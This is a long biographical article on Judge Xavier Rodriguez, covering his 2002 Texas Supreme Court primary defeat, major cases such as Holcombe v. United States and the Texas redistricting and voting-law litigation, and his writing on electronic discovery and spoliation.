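# Judge Xavier Rodriguez: Legal Career from the Supreme Court of Texas to the Western District of Texas

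## Training, law practice and fourteen months on the Supreme Court of Texas

Xavier Rodriguez, born in San Antonio in 1961, is a federal trial judge in his home city. Since August 2003 he has sat on the United States District Court for the Western District of Texas, which covers San Antonio, Austin, El Paso and much of west Texas. Before that he practiced employment law and spent fourteen months on the Supreme Court of Texas, the state's highest court for civil cases. He also teaches law and writes on electronic evidence and, since 2021, on artificial intelligence in legal work. His career is unusual because he has held office under two very different systems for choosing judges. He lost the Republican primary for his state court seat in March 2002, and the next year President George W. Bush appointed him to the federal court, where judges do not face election.

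### How Texas and the federal government choose judges

Texas chooses its judges in partisan elections. A candidate for one of the nine seats on the Supreme Court of Texas must win a party's nomination in a primary and then win the general election. A full term lasts six years. If a justice leaves early, the governor appoints a replacement, whom the state senate must confirm and who must then run for election. Rick Perry, who became governor in 2000, had made ten appointments to the court by late 2012 and had picked seven of its nine members, according to Ross Ramsey in KUT's *In Judicial Picks, Perry Reaches Past Executive Branch* (2012). Ramsey pointed out that appointees run and raise money as incumbents, with the governor's implicit endorsement.

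Federal judges are not elected. The president nominates them, the U.S. Senate confirms them, and they serve for life unless they resign or Congress removes them by impeachment. Supporters of judicial elections usually argue that judges who shape a state's law should be accountable to the people who live under it. Critics reply that hardly anyone knows who the candidates are, so party, money or the look of a name decides the vote. Rodriguez's one campaign is relevant to that criticism, though less clearly than people on either side have claimed.

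### Harvard, the Army Reserve and Fulbright & Jaworski

Rodriguez earned a bachelor's degree from Harvard in 1983. In 1987 he completed two degrees at the University of Texas, one in law and one from the Lyndon B. Johnson School of Public Affairs.

He was also a reserve officer through those years and reached the rank of captain in the Judge Advocate General's Corps, the Army's legal branch. Its officers prosecute and defend soldiers at courts-martial, advise commanders on the law, and help soldiers with matters such as wills and leases. His service ended in 1992 according to the biography on his court's website, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas' *U.S. District Judge Xavier Rodriguez*, but in 1993 according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Rodriguez, Xavier*. Both give 1983 as the start, when he had no law degree and could hardly have been serving as a military lawyer.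 He probably spent the early years in Armor, the Army's tank branch. An entry at Vote Smart, which collects candidates' biographies, lists service in both Armor and the legal corps.

Rodriguez joined the San Antonio office of Fulbright & Jaworski (now Norton Rose Fulbright) in 1987, where he worked in the litigation and the labor and employment sections and became a partner. The Texas Board of Legal Specialization certified him in labor and employment law in 1994, which requires experience, references and an examination. He qualified as a mediator in 1998. Senator Kay Bailey Hutchison told the Senate Judiciary Committee at the 2003 hearing on his federal nomination that he gave free legal help to Respite Care of San Antonio, a charity for families with disabled children. By 2001 he had practiced for fourteen years but had never been a judge.

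### Appointment and defeat

Perry appointed Rodriguez that summer to the seat vacated by Greg Abbott, who would soon be the Republican candidate for state attorney general. The Supreme Court of Texas' roster of its members, *Justices of the Supreme Court* (2001), lists 27 August 2001 as the day he took office, but his federal court's biography gives September. He was Perry's second appointee to the court, after Wallace Jefferson, who joined in April.

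Justices of a state supreme court read the lawyers' written arguments, question the lawyers in open court and decide points of law by majority vote. One justice writes the opinion, which explains the result and binds the lower courts. Unlike trial judges, they do not hear witnesses or seat juries.

Abbott's term had more than three years left, to the end of 2004. But a governor's appointment lasts only until the next general election, so Rodriguez had to run in 2002 for the rest of the term. He lost the Republican primary on 12 March, about six months after he joined the court, to Steven Wayne Smith, an Austin lawyer with his own practice.

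Two sets of vote totals are in circulation. One gives Smith 306,730 votes and Rodriguez 266,648, or 53.5 percent to 46.5. The Texas Secretary of State's *Race Summary Report* (2002), a tabulation of 21 March marked unofficial although every precinct had reported, gives 307,370 to 261,647, or 54 percent to 46. The Texas Tribune explained soon afterward that the state had to wait for the parties to check their own primaries, and that the parties' numbers kept changing. John Cornyn's vote in the Senate primary on the same ballot, for example, rose from 474,343 in the March tabulation to 478,825 in The Texas Tribune's *2002 Primary Elections*. The total more favorable to Rodriguez may therefore come from a later count. Smith won by at least 40,000 votes in both sets of totals.

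The difference in spending startled people. Rodriguez spent $558,000 and Smith $9,500, Beth Henary reported in the Washington Examiner's *On the Right Side of the Law* before the November election. That is about two dollars per vote for Rodriguez and three cents per vote for Smith. Appointed justices often draw primary challengers, as the reporter Morgan Smith (2010) noted in an article on the court, but the challengers rarely win.

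### Why he lost

Ramsey wrote that observers widely attributed Rodriguez's defeat to the difficulty of winning a Republican primary with a Hispanic surname, and Morgan Smith reported the same view among "some court watchers". The challenger, Smith, apparently agreed. Pema Levy, in *Mother Jones*, cited a *Houston Chronicle* report that he entered the race because "he thought a Hispanic wouldn't do well in the Republican primary." Levy also wrote that he had suggested Rodriguez was "underqualified" for his undergraduate place at Harvard. Both remarks are secondhand, but the *Chronicle* report, if accurate, is direct evidence of why the challenger chose to run against Rodriguez, though not that he was right about the voters.

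National figures show a similar pattern. The Center for American Progress, a liberal research group, found that in state high court elections from 2000 on, 90 percent of white incumbents kept their seats, compared with 80 percent of Black and 66 percent of Latino incumbents. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, has described a "surname challenge" that candidates of color report in some states. It cites Elsa Alcala, whom Perry appointed to Texas's highest criminal court. She decided against running in 2018 partly because she thought voters would hold her Hispanic surname against her. However, the re-election rates are not adjusted for party, state or money, and Alcala's prediction was not tested because she did not run.

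Henary rejected this reading, arguing that the voters' prejudice "seems ideological, not racial." Rodriguez called himself a moderate, while Smith ran as a self-described conservative in a primary that conservatives decide. Smith had also sued the University of Texas law school, which Rodriguez had attended, in the early 1990s on behalf of white applicants who said its affirmative action policy had kept them out. The case, *Hopwood v. Texas*, ended racial preferences in admissions at the state's public universities after a federal appeals court ruled for the applicants and the U.S. Supreme Court let the ruling stand. One of the *Hopwood* plaintiffs, David Rogers, managed Smith's campaign, and the lawyer who had led the university's defense supported Rodriguez. Henary added that other minority judges had won Republican primaries that year.

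Her last point is weaker than it looks, because the two she named, Wallace Jefferson and Dale Wainwright, are African American, and an uninformed voter could not have known this from their surnames. Ramsey's counterexample has a similar flaw. He observed that the Republicans who voted out another Perry appointee, David Medina, in 2012 also backed Ted Cruz for the U.S. Senate, but voters in a Senate race have far more information about the candidates than their names.

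The ideological explanation has its own problem, because it is unclear how voters learned about the lawsuit. Smith could not have told 300,000 people about it with $9,500. News coverage and word of mouth among activists must have reached some of them, but many of Smith's voters may have known nothing about either man. Only 4.66 percent of registered Texans voted in the contest, and about 53,000 people who chose a Republican candidate for lieutenant governor left this line of the ballot blank or never reached it. Voters who knew nothing about the candidates may have had only their names to go on, and "Smith" is a very familiar name.

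After winning, Smith gave the *El Paso Times* an explanation based on policy. The Texas Tribune's *Two Fumbles on the Same Play* (2002) quotes him as saying the party needed someone to "stand up for the English language and an end to racial preferences." He complained that Perry and Cornyn defended such preferences and were both studying Spanish. His ideological explanation was itself about language and ethnicity, and a voter persuaded by it might also have had views about a candidate named Xavier Rodriguez. This makes the two explanations harder to separate than Henary allowed.

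No simple explanation fits the returns. Rodriguez won Harris County, which contains Houston, by 54,920 to 24,342, according to the county's *Cumulative Report* (2002). Jefferson is a useful comparison because, like Rodriguez, he was a recent Perry appointee running on the same day to finish an unexpired term. His challenger was Sam Lee. Subtracting Harris County's votes from the Secretary of State's totals gives the results for the rest of the state.

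| Share of the vote | Harris County | Rest of Texas | Statewide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodriguez | 69.3% | 42.2% | 46.0% |
| Jefferson | 70.0% | 60.3% | 61.6% |

The two appointees did almost equally well in Houston, but elsewhere Rodriguez ran 18 points behind. His surname, Smith's surname and the lawsuit to Smith's credit were the same in both places, so something in Houston, perhaps endorsements, advertising or local press, seems to have helped both incumbents and canceled whatever hurt Rodriguez in the rest of the state. That would fit the idea that surnames matter most when voters know little about the candidates. It would fit equally well with Houston Republicans being more moderate, or more attentive to what business groups wanted. Vote totals don't show what voters knew or why they chose a candidate, so only a survey of primary voters at the time could have separated these explanations.

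Party leaders were embarrassed by the loss, whatever its cause. Democrats were accusing Republicans of hostility to minorities that year, and some Republicans wanted Wainwright to win his runoff to offset the loss.

### *State v. Hodges*

Rodriguez stayed on the court until November, and on 21 August 2002 he delivered its opinion in a case about another judge and the same primary. David Hodges had been a county judge in McLennan County, around Waco, for about twenty years. He was unopposed for the Democratic nomination in March 2002 and for the November election. But a friend was in a contested Republican race for district judge, so Hodges voted in the Republican primary, on the ballot that carried Rodriguez's name. When the county's Democratic chairman found out, he told Hodges that state law required him to remove Hodges from the November ballot.

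The law was section 162.015 of the Texas Election Code. As quoted in the opinion, printed in FindLaw's *The State of Texas v. David L. Hodges*, it bars a person who voted or ran in a primary from being the general-election nominee of any party except "the party holding the primary in which the person voted or was a candidate." Hodges had voted in one party's primary and run in the other's. He argued that the word "or" allowed him to be the nominee of either party and barred him only from being a third party's nominee. The State argued that running in another party's primary and voting in one were each disqualifying, so Hodges was ineligible because he had voted in another party's primary.

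Texas courts interpret limits on the right to hold office strictly and in favor of eligibility. If the section had two reasonable readings, the court had to adopt the one that excluded fewer people, so Hodges needed only a reasonable reading, even if another was better. Rodriguez conceded that Hodges's reading was "possible" but denied that it was reasonable. He reasoned that it would let a politician vote in one party's primary, run in another's, lose, and then seek the same office as the nominee of the party he had voted with, which is what the section exists to prevent. It also conflicted with the rest of the code, under which a voter belongs to one party for a whole election cycle and cannot, for example, vote in one party's primary and the other's runoff. Finally, the legislature had written "the party", while "a party" or "any party" would have better supported Hodges's reading.

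The remaining issue was whether the section was constitutional. The trial judge had found it unconstitutional as applied to Hodges, on the "specific and unique facts" of his case. Both sides accepted the test that the U.S. Supreme Court set out in *Anderson v. Celebrezze* (1983). Under that test, a law that severely burdens voters' rights must be narrowly drawn to serve a compelling state interest, while one that imposes only reasonable and nondiscriminatory limits will usually survive if the state has an important reason for it. The outcome therefore depended almost entirely on how heavy the burden was.

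At argument in July, the State's lawyer maintained that the section restricted Hodges's candidacy and affected his vote only secondarily, according to the transcript of the Supreme Court of Texas' *State of Texas v. Hodges* (2002). Rodriguez instead accepted that the section burdened the right to vote directly, but held that the burden was not severe. Hodges had voted in the primary he preferred, and he could vote for anyone in November and run under either party's label in a later year. The section required him to choose one party for one election cycle.

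Rodriguez weighed that against the State's interests in orderly primaries, in not misleading voters about a candidate's party, and in deterring "raiding", where supporters of one party vote in the other's primary to sway the result. Hodges reasonably answered that, because he had no opponent anywhere, his single vote could not have distorted his own race or confused anyone. Rodriguez replied that the court had to consider many candidates doing the same, and the Republicans' right to choose their nominees without a Democratic candidate's help. He added that courts could not check for raiding case by case, because ballots are secret and a voter's stated motive is hard to disprove. Hodges proposed a milder law that would let the offended party decide whether to keep its nominee. Rodriguez thought this would invite the internal feuds that automatic disqualification avoids, and would offer no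 protection when a party was itself behind the raiding.

The court reversed the trial judge and declared Hodges ineligible. The opinion is careful and follows precedent closely, but its reply to Hodges's best argument is open to question. Hodges had challenged the law only as it applied to him, and Rodriguez answered largely by pointing to what other candidates might do. Precedent allowed this reasoning, since a state need not prove that the harm it fears has ever occurred. The result was still hard on Hodges, who had been a judge for twenty years and would otherwise have been certain of re-election, and Rodriguez wrote that the court was "not unsympathetic".

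Rodriguez wrote in an aside that Hodges was legally a representative of the Democratic Party, "whatever the merits of a partisan judicial system may be, if any".

Smith took over the seat in November 2002 and lost it to Paul Green in the next Republican primary. Rodriguez returned to Fulbright & Jaworski as a partner and stayed there until he became a federal judge in August 2003.

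## Appointment to the federal bench and work as a trial judge

On 6 February 2003, three months after Rodriguez left the Supreme Court of Texas, the state's two U.S. senators, Republicans Kay Bailey Hutchison and John Cornyn, recommended him to the White House for a federal judgeship. The seat belonged to Edward Prado, whom President Bush was promoting to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The Senate confirmed Prado on 1 May, and Bush nominated Rodriguez the same day.

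### Hearing and confirmation

On 9 July the Senate Judiciary Committee dealt with Rodriguez and four other nominees in 42 minutes, according to the transcript in its *Confirmation Hearings on Federal Appointments* (2003). Cornyn presided and was the only committee member there. He had recommended three of the five nominees and expected all of them to be "non-controversial", so the hearing did little to test the nominees.

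Cornyn asked Rodriguez what he would do if he disagreed with a Supreme Court decision. Rodriguez answered that he would have "no discretion but to follow that regardless of my personal beliefs." Cornyn also asked how he would handle the caseload. Rodriguez replied that Prado had been guiding him for a couple of months, and that San Antonio's judges sometimes traveled to Del Rio and El Paso to help with the border cases. Silvestre Reyes, the congressman for El Paso, had just told the committee that federal criminal cases in the Western District had risen from 1,390 in 1994 to 4,425.

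In *Statement of Senator Patrick Leahy* (2003), Patrick Leahy of Vermont, the committee's senior Democrat, described the five as nominees with bipartisan support or "consensus nominees". He complained, however, that Republicans had never given a hearing to Enrique Moreno or Jorge Rangel, two Texans whom President Clinton had nominated to the Fifth Circuit.

Ballotpedia's *Xavier Rodriguez* records that the American Bar Association unanimously rated Rodriguez "well qualified", its highest rating, and that the Senate Judiciary Committee sent his nomination to the full Senate on 17 July. The Senate confirmed him by voice vote on 31 July. The Congressional Record (2003) shows roll calls of 96–0 and 95–0 for the two nominees just before him and none for Rodriguez. That same day, Democratic leader Tom Daschle explained why he would oppose a vote on William Pryor, an appeals court nominee. Democrats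 were also blocking Priscilla Owen, who had sat with Rodriguez on the Supreme Court of Texas. The parties were fighting over appeals court seats, while Rodriguez was nominated to a trial court. His commission, the document that formally appoints a judge, is dated 1 August.

### What a federal district judge does

A district judge runs a case from filing to judgment, usually alone. In a criminal case, the judge takes pleas, presides over the trial and passes sentence. In a civil case, the judge first decides whether the complaint states a claim that the law recognizes, then supervises discovery, in which each side hands over relevant information. Either side may then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on any point where the important facts are not in dispute. Any remaining issues go to a jury or to a bench trial, in which the judge decides the facts and must explain the result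 in written findings of fact and conclusions of law.

The Fifth Circuit can reverse a district judge's reading of the law whenever it disagrees, but it must accept the judge's findings of fact unless they are clearly wrong. A trial judge therefore has much more power over the facts of a case than over the law, and both standards of review mattered in Rodriguez's best-known cases.

### *Holcombe v. United States*

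On 5 November 2017, Devin Kelley, a former airman, killed 26 people and wounded 22 at the First Baptist Church in Sutherland Springs, outside San Antonio. He shot himself soon afterward. Federal law had barred him from buying guns since November 2012, when he pleaded guilty at a court-martial to assaulting his wife and infant stepson. But the Air Force never reported the conviction to the FBI, and Kelley passed background checks for four gun purchases between December 2014 and October 2017.

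Rodriguez explained how this happened in an order of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, *Holcombe et al v. United States of America* (January 2021). Air Force investigators took two sets of Kelley's fingerprints in 2011 and left them in his file. In December 2012, the agent in charge certified on a closing checklist that the prints and the verdict had gone to the FBI, which was untrue. The Air Force also knew that Kelley was dangerous. He had tried to buy guns online while a patient at a psychiatric hospital, and his commander had called him "likely to harm someone if released."

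Survivors and relatives sued under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which makes the United States liable for its employees' negligence where state law would make a private person liable. A judge tries these cases without a jury. Rodriguez therefore had to decide whether Texas law required the government to run its gun checks carefully, although no private person runs anything similar.

He rejected the plaintiffs' simplest theory, that breaking the Brady Act was negligence in itself, because Texas law had no matching duty. The 1993 act requires agencies to report such convictions. He accepted their theory of negligent undertaking, under which someone who takes on a service that others need for their protection must perform it with reasonable care, and is liable if carelessness raises the risk and causes physical harm.

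The government warned of "unprecedented liability" if people could sue whenever Congress enacted a statute. Rodriguez replied that the duty came from what the government did, not from the statute alone. The government had operated the background-check system since 1998, and the statute and regulations were evidence of what it had taken on. This fairly answers the objection as the government put it, but does not entirely remove the worry behind it, because agencies carry out many of the tasks Congress gives them.

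In the January order, Rodriguez found that the government had been careless. He dismissed a claim about poor training, because the act does not allow suits over an agency's policy choices, and left the cause of the deaths for trial. The bench trial ran from 7 to 20 April, according to his findings of 6 July in *Holcombe v. United States* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, 2021). He concluded that a proper report would more likely than not have deterred the attack, and assigned 60 percent of the responsibility to the government and 40 percent to Kelley.

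The division of fault drew the most criticism. In its appeal, the Justice Department did not excuse the Air Force's failure, but it argued that the United States was "certainly not more responsible for those acts than the murderer himself", as quoted in NPR's *DOJ appeal in Texas mass shooting case pleases NRA and puzzles gun* (2023). Rodriguez had already addressed this point; Legal Newsline reported his view that Texas law allows a judge to assign more of the fault to a negligent party than to a deliberate wrongdoer. He assigned the government more of the fault mainly because nobody else, including Kelley's family, knew as much as it did about the violence Kelley had threatened.

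The 60 percent finding mattered because in Texas a defendant who is more than 50 percent responsible can be made to pay all of the damages, while one at or below 50 percent pays only its own share. Kelley was dead, and the Supreme Court of Texas had ruled two weeks earlier that the victims could not sue the shop that sold him the rifle. A finding of 45 percent would have cut what the government owed by more than half. The evidence of what the Air Force knew supports a substantial share, but it is hard to see what evidence could distinguish 60 percent from 45.

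A second trial dealt with damages. The plaintiffs asked for $418 million and the government proposed about $32 million, according to the San Antonio television station KENS 5. In February 2022 Rodriguez awarded more than $230 million. According to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Government Faces Massive Civil Liability for Sutherland Springs Mass Shooting* (2022), his 185-page decision goes through the injuries of about 80 people, family by family. He wrote that there was "no satisfying way to determine the worth of these families' pain", and used other awards for death and injury as his guide, especially those against the federal government.

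The government had wanted Rodriguez to draw on compensation schemes that pay victims without deciding who was to blame. He refused because he had already found the government at fault, Texas Standard reported. One of the larger awards, according to the same report, was nearly $18 million to Kris Workman, who had been paralyzed by a bullet. Some claimants received nothing. A. J. Bellido de Luna, an assistant dean at St. Mary's University School of Law, where Rodriguez also teaches, told KENS 5 that the individual amounts were conservative.

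The appeal was awkward for the Biden administration, which favored wider background checks while its lawyers argued that a check might not have stopped Kelley. The National Rifle Association welcomed the argument. Jamal Alsaffar, a lawyer for the families, said the Justice Department was "walking right into the NRA's trap" and noted that the government had settled with the victims of shootings in Charleston and Parkland.

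In April 2023 the government agreed to pay $144.5 million to more than 75 plaintiffs, subject to court approval of some of the terms. The U.S. Department of Justice said in *Justice Department Reaches Multimillion Dollar Civil Settlement in Principle in Sutherland Springs* that the agreement would resolve the appeals. The sum is about 63 percent of what Rodriguez had awarded, close to the 60 percent of fault he had assigned to the government, though that may be a coincidence. The families gave up a large part of the judgment but avoided the risk of losing all of it. Because of the settlement, the Fifth Circuit did not rule on his theory of duty or his apportionment of fault.

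### *Perez v. Abbott*

Rodriguez was one of three judges who heard the Texas redistricting litigation, which began in 2011. Federal law requires a three-judge panel, with at least one appeals court judge, when someone challenges the constitutionality of a state's congressional or legislative districts. Congress created such panels in 1910 to prevent a single federal judge from blocking a state's laws. In 1976, it limited them mostly to redistricting cases. Appeals go directly to the U.S. Supreme Court.

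The other members were Orlando Garcia, a San Antonio district judge appointed by Clinton, and Jerry Smith, a Fifth Circuit judge appointed by Reagan. The challengers claimed that Texas had drawn its maps to weaken Latino and Black voters, who accounted for most of the population growth that gave the state four new seats in Congress.

The final appeal depended on the history of the maps. In 2011 Texas still needed federal approval, known as preclearance, before it could change its election rules. Its new maps had not been approved as the 2012 elections approached, so the panel drew temporary ones. The Supreme Court threw those out in January 2012 because the panel had given too little weight to the legislature's choices. The panel then drew a second set that stayed closer to the legislature's plans. In 2013 the legislature adopted the second set as permanent law, with small changes to the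 state House map.

In 2017 Rodriguez and Garcia found, over Smith's dissent, that the 2011 maps were intentionally discriminatory. That summer the panel held that the discrimination persisted in parts of the 2013 maps, and it ruled against two congressional districts and several state House districts. Texas argued that it had adopted the court's own maps to end the lawsuit. The panel answered that those maps had been temporary and rushed, and that the legislature had made no real effort to remove the faults of the 2011 maps before making the court's maps permanent.

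The Supreme Court reversed almost all of this in *Abbott v. Perez* (2018), by five votes to four. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the panel had wrongly required Texas to prove that it had cured what an earlier legislature had done. Because courts presume that a legislature acts in good faith, he wrote, the challengers had to prove that the 2013 legislature meant to discriminate. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the panel had examined direct and circumstantial evidence of what lawmakers intended in 2013, and that the majority should have deferred to its findings.

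The disagreement is partly about how to read a long opinion that offers some support for both readings. The panel discussed the events of 2013 at length, but it also faulted the legislature for failing to cure the earlier taint, which is the reasoning Alito objected to. The state's explanation was still strong, because a legislature that adopts a court's map has an obvious motive other than discrimination, even if the court has called the map provisional.

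The justices upheld only the ruling on House District 90, in Fort Worth. They agreed that the legislature had relied on race when it redrew the district to raise its Latino share, without good evidence that the Voting Rights Act required this. In 2019 the panel declined the challengers' request to place Texas under preclearance again as a remedy.

### *La Union del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott*

Rodriguez heard the next large election case alone. Texas passed Senate Bill 1 in 2021, after a presidential election in which Harris County had tried drive-through and overnight voting. The law banned both and added rules on mail ballots, help for voters, poll watchers and paid canvassing. Many groups sued, including La Unión del Pueblo Entero, a community organization in the Rio Grande Valley, and together they challenged about two dozen provisions. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Cases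 for Xavier Rodriguez* lists him as the judge in this case and in related suits, including one by the federal government.

The Fifth Circuit reversed him twice before the trial began. In March 2022 it overturned his refusal to let Republican Party committees join the case in defense of the law, ruling that they had a right to do so. In May 2023 it reversed his order that state legislators hand over documents about the bill, holding that legislative privilege protected the documents even where the legislators had communicated with outsiders. The second reversal mattered more because lawmakers' private messages are among the few possible sources of proof of a discriminatory motive.

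The bench trial opened in September 2023 and lasted about six weeks. Rodriguez decided the case in stages, and made one of the main rulings in August, before the trial began. He later used the trial record to test AI tools.

That ruling concerned S.B. 1's requirement that people who vote by mail write a driver's license number or part of a Social Security number on both the application and the ballot envelope. Officials must reject a ballot if the number does not match the voter's record. They rejected about one in eight mail ballots in the March 2022 primary, mostly for this reason. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids officials to deny someone a vote over a paperwork error that is not "material" to whether the person is qualified. Rodriguez reasoned that Texas defines a qualified voter by matters such as age, citizenship and residence, and that a missing number does not affect any of them.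 The state's own records also had gaps and errors, so an eligible voter could write a correct number and still be rejected.

The Fifth Circuit suspended his order that December and reversed it in August 2025. Judge James Ho wrote that the number helps confirm that voters are who they claim to be, and that officials cannot tell whether someone is qualified without knowing who the person is. This reasonably explains why a state would want the number, but it is less convincing when applied to the voters whose ballots were rejected, since many of them were the registered voters they claimed to be. The rejection rate shows the burden the rule imposed on voters, but it doesn't determine what "material" means.

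In September 2024 Rodriguez struck down a ban on what the law calls vote harvesting. The ban made it a felony to pay someone to speak to voters in person, in the presence of a ballot, to win votes for a candidate or measure. He found it too vague because a paid canvasser could not know whether a mail ballot on a kitchen table made an ordinary conversation a crime. He also held that it restricted political speech far more than necessary to prevent fraud.

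The Fifth Circuit suspended this order in October, about three weeks before the presidential election. It relied on the principle from the Supreme Court's *Purcell v. Gonzalez* (2006) that federal courts should not ordinarily change election rules shortly before an election. The principle is meant mainly to avoid confusing voters and officials. It applies less obviously to an order that stopped prosecutions and left ballots and polling places unchanged, though the order came late and people had already begun to vote by mail.

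On 11 October, four days before the Fifth Circuit suspended the vote-harvesting order, Rodriguez also ruled on S.B. 1's limits on help for voters. The federal Voting Rights Act lets a voter who is blind, disabled or unable to read choose almost anyone as a helper, except an employer or a union representative. S.B. 1 required helpers to swear a longer oath and disclose information about themselves, and made it a crime to pay them for help with mail ballots. Texas argued that the rules protected vulnerable voters from pressure. Rodriguez held that several of them conflicted with the federal right because they left voters fewer people to choose from, and Texas appealed.

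The Clearinghouse lists the case as ongoing. It also has an entry for a Xavier Rodriguez who was a defense lawyer in *City of San Antonio v. Texas* in 2017. That entry is either a mistake or refers to another person, since federal law forbids a sitting judge from practicing law.

### Administrative work and present status

Besides hearing cases, Rodriguez has helped run the courts. His biography at the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas lists him as chair of the court's information technology committee and a member of the Committee on Judicial Resources of the Judicial Conference, the federal courts' national policy-making body. He has also served on a Fifth Circuit judges' committee that writes model criminal jury instructions, and as the judges' liaison with the government's property agency on San Antonio's new federal courthouse.

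The *San Antonio Express-News* reported in 2013 that Rodriguez was a possible candidate for the Fifth Circuit, but he has remained a trial judge. Federal judges may take senior status, which is semi-retirement with a lighter caseload, at 65 if they have served for fifteen years. Rodriguez turned 65 in 2026. The Federal Judicial Center records no move to senior status, so he is still in active service.

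## Electronic discovery, law teaching and the Sedona Conference

Most federal civil cases, unlike *Holcombe*, settle or end on a motion before trial, and the outcome often depends on what each side learned in discovery. Rodriguez has written more about discovery than about any other subject since he became a federal judge, judging by the publications listed in St. Mary's University School of Law's *The Hon. Xavier Rodriguez*. In articles published in 2015 and 2018, he criticized two decisions of the Supreme Court of Texas, his former court, about evidence that a party had lost or might not have searched for properly.

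E-discovery is discovery of electronic material such as email, messages and databases. Once a lawsuit is likely, a party must preserve relevant evidence, so its lawyers issue a legal hold, an instruction to employees not to delete it. The lawyers then find out who has the data, collect copies, search them, remove privileged documents and hand over the rest. Early mistakes are the most serious because lawyers cannot search for evidence that no longer exists. Rodriguez edited a handbook, *Essentials of E-Discovery*, which the State Bar of Texas's publishing arm issued in 2014 and again in 2021.

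Federal rules require the two sides to meet early and send the judge a discovery plan, and Rodriguez has his own form for the plan. The judge can then limit how many people's email a party must search, have the party start with the most promising sources, or make the requesting side share the cost.

### Preserving evidence

The duty to preserve evidence can begin before anyone sues. In Texas, it arises when a party knows or should know that there is a "substantial chance" of a claim and that it holds relevant evidence. Rodriguez (2016) explained in *E-discovery Update*, a paper for a conference in Austin, that a substantial chance means more than an abstract possibility or an unwarranted fear. A legal hold must stop the automatic deletion of old files. Disputes usually concern whether a party should have foreseen the lawsuit and whether it kept enough evidence.

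Spoliation is the loss or destruction of evidence that a party had a duty to keep. The leading Texas case, *Brookshire Brothers v. Aldridge* (2014), involved a grocery store's video. Jerry Aldridge slipped on grease near a rotisserie chicken display. The camera recorded his fall, but a table hid the floor. According to Simmons's *Hot Cases and Emerging Law* (2014), the store saved eight minutes of the recording, refused Aldridge's request for a copy, and let its system erase the rest of that day's footage. The erased footage might have mattered because a Texas store is liable for a spill only if it knew or should have known about it, which often depends on how long the spill had been there.

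The trial judge let jurors hear how the video had disappeared and told them they could hold the loss against the store. They awarded Aldridge $1.06 million, according to Bracewell's *Texas Supreme Court Clarifies Spoliation Under Texas Law*. The Supreme Court of Texas reversed. Under its new procedure, which Jones Day's *The New Texas Two-Step* (2014) sets out, the judge decides outside the jury's presence whether spoliation occurred and then chooses the remedy. The judge may tell jurors to hold the loss against a party only if the party meant to conceal or destroy evidence. The one exception is negligence that leaves the other side with no meaningful way to present its case. Morgan Lewis (2014) explained that the court found no intent by the store and no such harm to Aldridge, who had other evidence.

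The ruling is sensible because jurors who hear at length about a missing video may punish the store for losing it instead of deciding whether the store was careless about the grease. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Brookshire Brothers, Ltd. v. Aldridge* notes that jurors can now learn of lost evidence only in the most egregious cases.

Rodriguez published "Brookshire Brothers: Cleanup on Aisle 9. The Current Messy State of Spoliation Law" in the *St. Mary's Law Journal* in 2015. In *Brookshire Brothers*, the Supreme Court of Texas counted "willful blindness" as intentional spoliation. Rodriguez called its use of "willful" problematic in a 2016 paper because courts define the word differently, sometimes to include recklessness. A company might receive a letter threatening a lawsuit, know that its email system deletes everything after 30 days, and never get around to turning the deletion off. The court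 wrote that a party who "intentionally allows" such a system to erase evidence is not merely negligent, but this company may never have decided to let the deletion continue.

The strongest argument against punishing carelessness is the cost to companies. *Reconsidering Spoliation Doctrine Through the Lens of Tort Law*, a comment in the *Temple Law Review*, blames uncertain rules for companies keeping far too much data at "staggering financial costs." That supports a demanding standard, but it also supports Rodriguez's complaint, since a standard that depends on an unclear word leaves companies unsure how to comply. Simmons, a former Texas appeals court justice, likewise predicted that the new limits on what jurors may hear would create much uncertainty for trial courts.

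Rodriguez does not apply *Brookshire Brothers* in his own court, because federal judges use federal law on lost evidence. Since December 2015, the federal rule on electronic evidence has also reserved the harshest penalties for a party that intended to deprive the other side of the evidence. But if a careless loss harms the other side, the judge can take milder steps, such as letting the jury hear about the loss.

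### Search, review and production

After the hold, lawyers must find out which employees have relevant material and where they keep it, then copy it without altering details such as dates. In *Meta-Discovery* (2018), Rodriguez and David Horan, a federal magistrate judge in Dallas, collected cases in which this went badly. One company had an IT department but left the search to a human resources manager, who admitted he did not fully understand its systems. The judge made the company pay the plaintiff's expenses for bringing the problem to court. Another company was late with its legal hold, let executives collect their own files, and gathered email with a single search term. In that case the judge allowed a forensic examination, in which a specialist inspects the computers themselves.

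The simplest way to search is with a list of words, which is cheap but crude. A search for "grease" would miss an email about the slick spot by the chickens, while a search for "chicken" would return every supplier's invoice. A party can also choose terms that find nothing relevant. In *Wallace v. Tesoro Corp.* (2016), from Rodriguez's district, the company used a restriction that was "virtually guaranteed to avoid finding relevant ESI" (electronically stored information).

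In technology-assisted review, a lawyer who knows the case marks a sample of documents as relevant or irrelevant. The software compares the two groups and scores every other document by how closely it resembles the relevant ones. The lawyer corrects some of the results, the software recalculates, and they repeat this until corrections make little difference. Reviewers then usually read only the documents that score above a cutoff.

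Lawyers can use an elusion test to check what a search missed. They draw a random sample from the discarded documents and count the relevant ones. Suppose a search finds 36,000 relevant documents and discards 900,000 others. If 15 of 1,500 sampled discards are relevant, or 1 percent, the search probably missed about 9,000 relevant documents. It therefore found about 80 percent of the roughly 45,000 total. Whether that is enough depends on the case, since the rules have never required perfection. The test also works for ordinary word searches. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown* (2018) describes how Judge Iain Johnston applied it to such a search in an Illinois case, *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt*.

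A harder dispute is whether the other side may see the documents used to train the software. An opponent might want even the irrelevant ones, because a lawyer who wrongly marks documents as irrelevant trains the software to discard others like them. But Bauer (2018) pointed out that irrelevant files can contain medical information or evidence of love affairs, which clients have good reason to keep private. Supporters of disclosure argue that openness at this stage prevents more expensive fights later.

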